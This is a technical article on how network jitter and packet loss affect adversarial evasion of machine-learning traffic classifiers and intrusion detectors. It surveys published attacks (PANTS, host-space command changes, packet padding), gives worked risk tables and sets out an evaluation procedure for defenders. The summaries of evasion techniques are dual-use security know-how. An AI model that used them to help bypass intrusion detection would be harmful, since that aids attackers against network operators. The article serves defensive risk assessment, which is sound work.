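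Adding noise to recorded copies avoids these problems for users, because the real packets continue without delay. A gateway that sent one packet of fixed size every 20 ms, with dummy packets to fill the gaps, would erase every timing perturbation, but also every timing difference that the classifier could use to tell a video call from a download.

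## How should the channel enter an assessment of practical risk?

Surviving jitter and loss is only one condition for an altered flow to cause harm. The adversary also needs access to the packets, enough knowledge of the classifier to choose a useful change, and traffic that still works after the change. The wrong label must then lead to some harm. The channel affects all of these conditions, as the table shows.

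| Condition | How an attack can fail | What the channel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Access to packets | The adversary controls only one direction of the flow | The channel begins where the adversary last handles the packet |
| Knowledge of the classifier | The classifier ignores the altered feature | Delay and loss blur any feedback the adversary gets |
| Valid, working traffic | Added delay makes a call unusable | The network's delay comes on top of the adversary's |
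| Survival in transit | Jitter hides an added delay | It can erase the perturbation |
| A harmful result | One missed flow is not enough | It determines how many flows get through |

An evaluator can rarely put a probability on an adversary's access or knowledge. It is more useful to specify both in a scenario, such as an adversary who controls one laptop inside the network and can guess common flow features, and measure what happens. Multiplying separate probabilities also risks double counting. If 80 per cent of altered flows fool a classifier directly and 40 per cent fool it after crossing the channel, the 40 per cent already accounts for whether the alterations survive the channel.

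### Are these attacks practical?

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) judges an attack by five kinds of power: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, the ability to observe its decisions, and the ability to alter either packets or features. It considers an attack most realistic when the adversary alters real packets, knows only some of the features and gets no feedback. All five powers describe what the adversary has at the outset, so they don't cover what the network does to the packets afterwards.

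elShehaby and Matrawy hold that evasion attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors remain impractical. They sort the obstacles into three groups: what the adversary knows, whether the adversary alters features or packets, and how often the defender retrains the model. Delay and loss between sender and sensor have no entry in this taxonomy. Network load comes up only later in the paper, as a nuisance for an adversary who tries to infer a detector's decisions from side effects such as its response time.

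Their case therefore doesn't depend on the channel. Adding the channel would strengthen their case against attacks that rely on small delays, but hardly at all against the attack they consider most practical, which adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, because jitter doesn't alter that padding. The weakness they identify in that attack is that, without feedback, random padding may make malicious flows easier to detect.

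Earlier work by the same researchers shows how easily an adversary's deliberate disturbances can be confused with those on the network path. *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scores flow features from 0 to 1 by how easily an adversary can alter them. The score is the geometric mean of five components, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The destination address scores zero because changing it would send the attack elsewhere. The threat model lists delay, loss and duplication as deliberate actions by the adversary, and the score does not measure whether a change would survive the same disturbances on the path. The longest gap between packets sent by the client scores high, even though it is one of the features that jitter disturbs most.

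Retraining the detector is another obstacle for attackers. elShehaby and Matrawy attacked three detectors by editing feature vectors, using knowledge of the model that was either current or one or two days old. With current knowledge, the attack cut a support vector machine's accuracy from 99.8 to 15.0 per cent, but accuracy returned to 99.8 per cent after one day's retraining. The same attack cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.7 to 75.6 per cent, and one day's retraining brought it back to 93.8 per cent.

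That adversary never updated the attack. Wu and colleagues let both sides retrain for four rounds, and their system still obtained its target label for 43.5 per cent of flows. The system received each flow's whole opening window before altering it, so the figure is an upper bound for live traffic. Still, retraining alone does not remove the threat.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) argue that operators should prepare for, or at least be aware of, the possibility of an adversary who knows the whole system, because secrecy is a poor defence. Their tool, PANTS, helps operators find such an adversary's options before anyone else does.

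PANTS first uses a standard attack to find a feature vector that the classifier mislabels. This vector may be impossible, for example if its shortest gap between packets exceeds its longest. PANTS therefore ranks the altered features by how much they changed and passes them one at a time to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules. The rules describe how packets produce features, what the adversary can do and what the application can tolerate. If no packet sequence fits a feature's value, PANTS drops that value and moves on to the next feature. It then computes the features of the resulting packets and checks that the classifier still mislabels them.

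Jin and Apostolaki tested three tasks: detecting virtual private networks, identifying mobile applications and estimating video quality. An adversary at one end of the connection could add delay of up to 20 per cent of the flow's duration, inject up to 20 packets and pad up to 20 per cent of packets. An adversary on the path could only add delay. Across tasks, models and adversaries, PANTS found a valid adversarial version of a flow with a median success rate of 35.31 per cent, compared with 19.57 per cent for *Amoeba* and 10.31 per cent for the method of Nasr and colleagues.

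Success rates vary widely around the median. In one use case, the adversary at an end host succeeded against three neural networks between 81 and nearly 100 per cent of the time. PANTS also counts any wrong label as a success, and causing any wrong label is easier than causing a chosen one.

These experiments altered public recordings, so 35.31 per cent measures how often a valid perturbation exists, not how often one would survive a real network path. Exposure to jitter depends on the flow's duration. A limit of 20 per cent allows 2 seconds of added delay in a 10-second flow, far more than ordinary jitter, but only 20 milliseconds (ms) in a 100 ms flow. Separately, Wu and colleagues write in their review of earlier methods that the solver often finds no valid sequence under realistic jitter.

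An attacker may need to know less about the target model than it seems. When Jin and Apostolaki designed flows to fool one application classifier and tried them on another, more than half usually worked. However, all the classifiers had learned from the same training data, and an outsider would have to find similar data. Access to data is also why elShehaby and Matrawy object to another attack, in which the adversary has half of the target's training set.

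Worst-case assumptions make sense for anything an adversary might find out, such as the details of the classifier or how busy a path usually is. A sensible worst case therefore assumes that the adversary knows the classifier fully and that network conditions are as favourable to the attack as they plausibly get, but it still treats individual delays and losses as random.

### What a worst-case test can miss

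Researchers who doubt that adversarial traffic attacks are practical still use them as stress tests. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy give the adversary full access to the model and its features, which they call intentionally generous. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that shallow networks with fewer features were harder to fool. They reason that a simple design that withstands this adversary should do even better against a realistic one.

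*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) likewise presents attacks with full knowledge as an upper bound on vulnerability. The bound holds only for the changes tested, which were at most 0.1 in scaled feature values, so it does not cover an adversary who alters the traffic more drastically.

Tests on feature vectors can also overstate the risk by counting impossible traffic. Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran two feature-space attacks on a neural network and checked whether the altered features were still consistent with one another. At the largest permitted change, almost every successful evasion that altered traffic volume, alone or with other features, broke at least one of the relationships tested, while records computed from actual packets broke none. Nassiri et al. (2026), in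 *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, rightly treat their own feature-space results as a weakness of the model rather than as evidence that every altered record corresponds to real traffic.

### A changed setting instead of a fine-tuned perturbation

An adversary may not need to compute a perturbation. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) argue in *What is the Problem Space?* that real attackers would first try a slightly different command on a computer they already control. They call this a host-space perturbation. They found no test of such a change in the 201 papers they examined by hand, and only 12 of those papers had collected new traffic from a real network.

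Their main example is a tool that guesses passwords for remote logins. One character in its command determines whether the tool makes several guesses over each connection or opens a new connection for every guess. The attack has the same goal either way, but the flows look quite different, and their average duration differed by a factor of more than four.

Verkerken and colleagues ran both versions in a home network with more than 35 active devices and trained five classifiers to recognise one version at a time. All five detected the version they were trained on almost perfectly. When trained on the version with several guesses per connection, four missed every flow of the other version and the fifth detected 49 per cent. When trained on the other version, three missed every flow of the version with several guesses and two detected them all.

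In the same paper, Verkerken and colleagues also tested disturbance by itself, running the original command under 24 simulated combinations of delay (10, 25 or 100 ms), loss, corruption and duplication (each 0 or 5 per cent). One classifier missed every attack. The others still detected between 72.9 and 99.3 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent without disturbance. The paper presents these settings as chosen by the attacker, but a bad network path could produce similar conditions by chance. Up to 27 per cent of attack flows could then escape the other classifiers without any adversarial change.

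Nobody has combined the two tests by sending the changed version over a disturbed path, but it would probably survive. Jitter of a few tens of milliseconds cannot turn six short connections into one long one, and neither can the loss of a few packets that TCP resends. A defender who relied on the channel to erase small timing changes would therefore gain almost nothing against this attack.

Simulating the change by editing records would also mislead. When Verkerken and colleagues multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and adjusted the dependent features, three of the five classifiers missed every edited flow, although they recognised the real version almost perfectly. Verkerken and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to run the command and use the traffic recorded at the router, even when the attack replays an edited recording. The router's recording includes the channel's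 effects up to that point.

### Averaging over network conditions

A single evasion rate cannot describe a path that is quiet at night and congested in the evening. The evaluator can instead divide the network conditions into groups, measure each group and take a weighted average. If θₖ denotes one group of conditions and wₖ is the share of attack flows expected to meet it, the average net evasion rate is

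N = Σ wₖ [E(θₖ) − C(θₖ)].

E is the evasion rate of perturbed flows, and C is the rate at which unperturbed flows receive the same label. The figures in this example are invented.

| Conditions | Share of flows | Perturbed flows that evade | Unperturbed flows that evade | Net evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet wired path | 50% | 78% | 3% | 75 points |
| Busy wired path | 30% | 60% | 6% | 54 points |
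| Congested mobile path | 20% | 30% | 14% | 16 points |
| Weighted average | | 63% | 6.1% | 56.9 points |

The report should give both the average result, 56.9 points, and the most favourable result for the adversary, 75 points. The higher figure applies to an adversary who can wait for a quiet wired path, which is available half the time. The report should also state how often the favourable condition occurs, because one that occurs once a year deserves less weight.

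The choice of weights can affect the average more than sampling error does. With 400 perturbed and 400 unperturbed flows in each group, all independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is about 3 points either way. If the congested mobile path carries 50 per cent of attack flows and the quiet path only 20 per cent, the average drops to 39.2 points. The weights should also reflect the adversary's traffic rather than the typical customer's, since most customers may use mobile phones while attacks come from rented servers.

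The net evasion rate measures how much evasion the perturbation adds. Total exposure depends on the ordinary evasion rate, because a malicious flow that evades detection can do as much harm whether or not the perturbation was the cause. On the congested mobile path, 30 per cent of malicious flows evade detection, and nearly half of those would have done so without the perturbation. Better training on noisy traffic would help more there than a defence against perturbations.

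### Ten attempts instead of one

The channel's effect on a whole attack depends on how many flows must evade detection. Suppose the channel halves the evasion rate from 80 to 40 per cent and the adversary sends ten flows with independent outcomes. If one evasion is enough, the attack fails only when all ten flows are detected, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 per cent. If all ten must evade detection, the chance is 0.4¹⁰, or 0.01 per cent.

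| Flows that must evade | Chance without the channel | Chance with the channel |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 67.8% | 1.2% |
| All 10 | 10.7% | 0.01% |

The same halving hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one malicious message to arrive, but it is close to decisive for one who must keep ten consecutive connections disguised. An evaluator therefore has to state the adversary's goal before judging whether a fall of 40 percentage points matters.

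This estimate also needs a control, because some unperturbed flows may evade the classifier. If 5 per cent do, the chance that at least one of ten unperturbed flows will evade it is 40 per cent. The perturbation then raises the chance of at least one success from 40 to 99.4 per cent.

**Correlated conditions** change the probabilities at both ends of the table. Ten flows sent within a minute probably meet the same congestion. Suppose the 40 per cent average comes from a 75 per cent evasion rate on a quiet path and 5 per cent on a congested one, each equally likely, and that all ten flows meet the same conditions. The chance of at least one success falls from 99.4 to 70 per cent, because congestion now affects every attempt. Since all ten flows can also share a quiet path, the chance that they all succeed rises from 0.01 to 2.8 per cent.

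An adversary who needs only one success can recover most of the lost chance of success by spreading attempts over several days or paths. An adversary who needs every flow to pass would rather send them together in a quiet period. Assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently therefore overstates the risk from the first adversary when the attempts are close together, and can greatly understate the risk from the second.

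**Alerts from failed attempts** make repetition risky for the attacker. With a 40 per cent evasion rate, ten flows produce six alerts on average, compared with two at 80 per cent. Apruzzese and colleagues note that many attempts in a short time can also trigger simpler detectors of unusual traffic volume, while slow attempts can take days or weeks. The attacker may not know which attempts failed, because the alerts go to the defender's staff. The attacker can get feedback more easily if the system automatically blocks what it detects, or if they can buy the same product and test it privately.

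The next table gives the chance that at least one of up to ten independent flows evades detection, if each detected flow has a fixed chance of making the defender shut the attacker out before the next attempt.

| Chance that an alert ends the attack | Evasion rate 80% | Evasion rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 57.1% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 40.0% |

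If every alert ends the attack, success depends on the first flow alone, so halving the evasion rate halves the chance of success. If nobody acts on alerts, the channel makes almost no difference. The channel's protective value therefore depends partly on how quickly people respond. Ten flows sent within a second may all arrive before anyone reads the first alert, in which case the top row applies.

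### An evaluation procedure

A defender can test this on an isolated network with their own classifier. The order of the steps matters, and most published tests apply jitter and packet loss too early or not at all.

1. **State the scenario and the observation point.** The report should say where the adversary alters packets, where the sensor records them and which links lie between. One flow can cross two different channels. In the design tested by Wu and colleagues, a proxy beside the user alters outgoing packets and a relay beyond the censor alters incoming ones, so the incoming packets may travel much further before the censor records them.

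2. **Perturb first, then disturb.** The evaluator fixes the altered flow before drawing any random delay or loss, and records it at both the sender and the sensor.

3. **Send unperturbed controls.** The evaluator sends clean and altered copies of the same flows through the channel in random order, and also classifies both without it.

4. **Vary jitter and loss separately, then together.** Separate tests show which disturbance causes a fall in evasion. Joint tests are necessary because the effects may not add up. If jitter alone lowers the net evasion rate by 10 points and loss alone by 15, the two together could lower it by much more than 25, for example because retransmitted packets arrive late and out of position.

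5. **Test a channel-unaware and a channel-aware version.** The second version includes the channel in its design, using different random draws from those in the final test. A large gap between the two means that the apparent protection depends on the adversary's ignorance.

6. **Check that the traffic still works.** Suppose an application tolerates a 25 per cent increase in duration. A perturbation that adds 20 per cent passes a check at the sender, but fails if the network adds another 10. The check belongs at the receiving program, after both delays.

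7. **Report rates with confidence intervals.** The report should contain the evasion rate, the control rate and the net evasion rate for every setting, then the weighted average and the most favourable conditions. The evaluator should measure those conditions again with new flows.

Five levels of jitter and four of loss make 20 settings. Sending 400 flows of each version (clean, channel-unaware and channel-aware) at every setting requires 24,000 transmissions. At 0.6 seconds per flow, these take four hours in sequence, so the time required is not a good reason to leave the channel out.

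The confidence intervals have to allow for flows that share conditions. For a rate near 50 per cent, 400 independent flows give a margin of about 5 points either way. If the evaluator sends them in 20 batches of 20 and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 flows contain as much information as 83 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 11 points. Many short batches at different times are better than a few long ones. An evaluator who computes the interval by resampling should resample whole batches.

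A result of zero also needs a confidence interval. If none of 400 independent flows evades the classifier, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that evasion rate, an adversary who could send 1,000 flows without consequences would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### When the channel changes the risk

Leaving out the channel biases assessments in different directions and by different amounts. The table shows when each mistake is most likely.

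| | Omitting the channel probably overstates risk | Relying on the channel probably understates risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the traffic | Small delays or exact packet positions | Padding, or a different pattern of connections |
| Sensor's position | Beyond radio hops or busy queues | On the adversary's local network |
| Adversary's preparation | Assumes a perfect path | Allows for typical jitter and loss |
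| Choice of time | Must send at once | Can wait for a quiet path |
| Label required | One particular label | Any wrong label |
| Successes required | Nearly every flow | One flow |

Most real cases will have features from both columns. A person disguising a long video call as another application needs one particular label throughout, which makes the channel a serious obstacle, but the disguise may rely on padding instead of timing. Malware that sends a single message needs to succeed only once, but it has few packets in which to repeat a timing pattern. The evaluator has to measure such cases rather than count the entries in each column.

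Channel noise is also an unreliable safeguard because the defender usually wants less of it. Replacing a congested link improves customers' calls, but it also lets an adversary's timing changes survive more often. A risk assessment that relied on the old link's jitter is then out of date, even though the classifier is the same. The operator should repeat the test after any major change to the network or the sensor's position.

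A defender can act more directly on the classifier by retraining it on adversarial traffic. Verkerken and colleagues retrained their models on flows from each changed command and then detected more than 99.9 per cent of new flows from the same command, with no loss of performance on the original data. However, retraining on one variant does not cover all the others. Jin and Apostolaki retrained classifiers on flows generated by PANTS and made them 52.7 per cent more robust on average, with little change in accuracy. Neither experiment tested the retrained classifiers on traffic sent over a path with heavy jitter or loss, so a defender still needs to check them under the network's own conditions.
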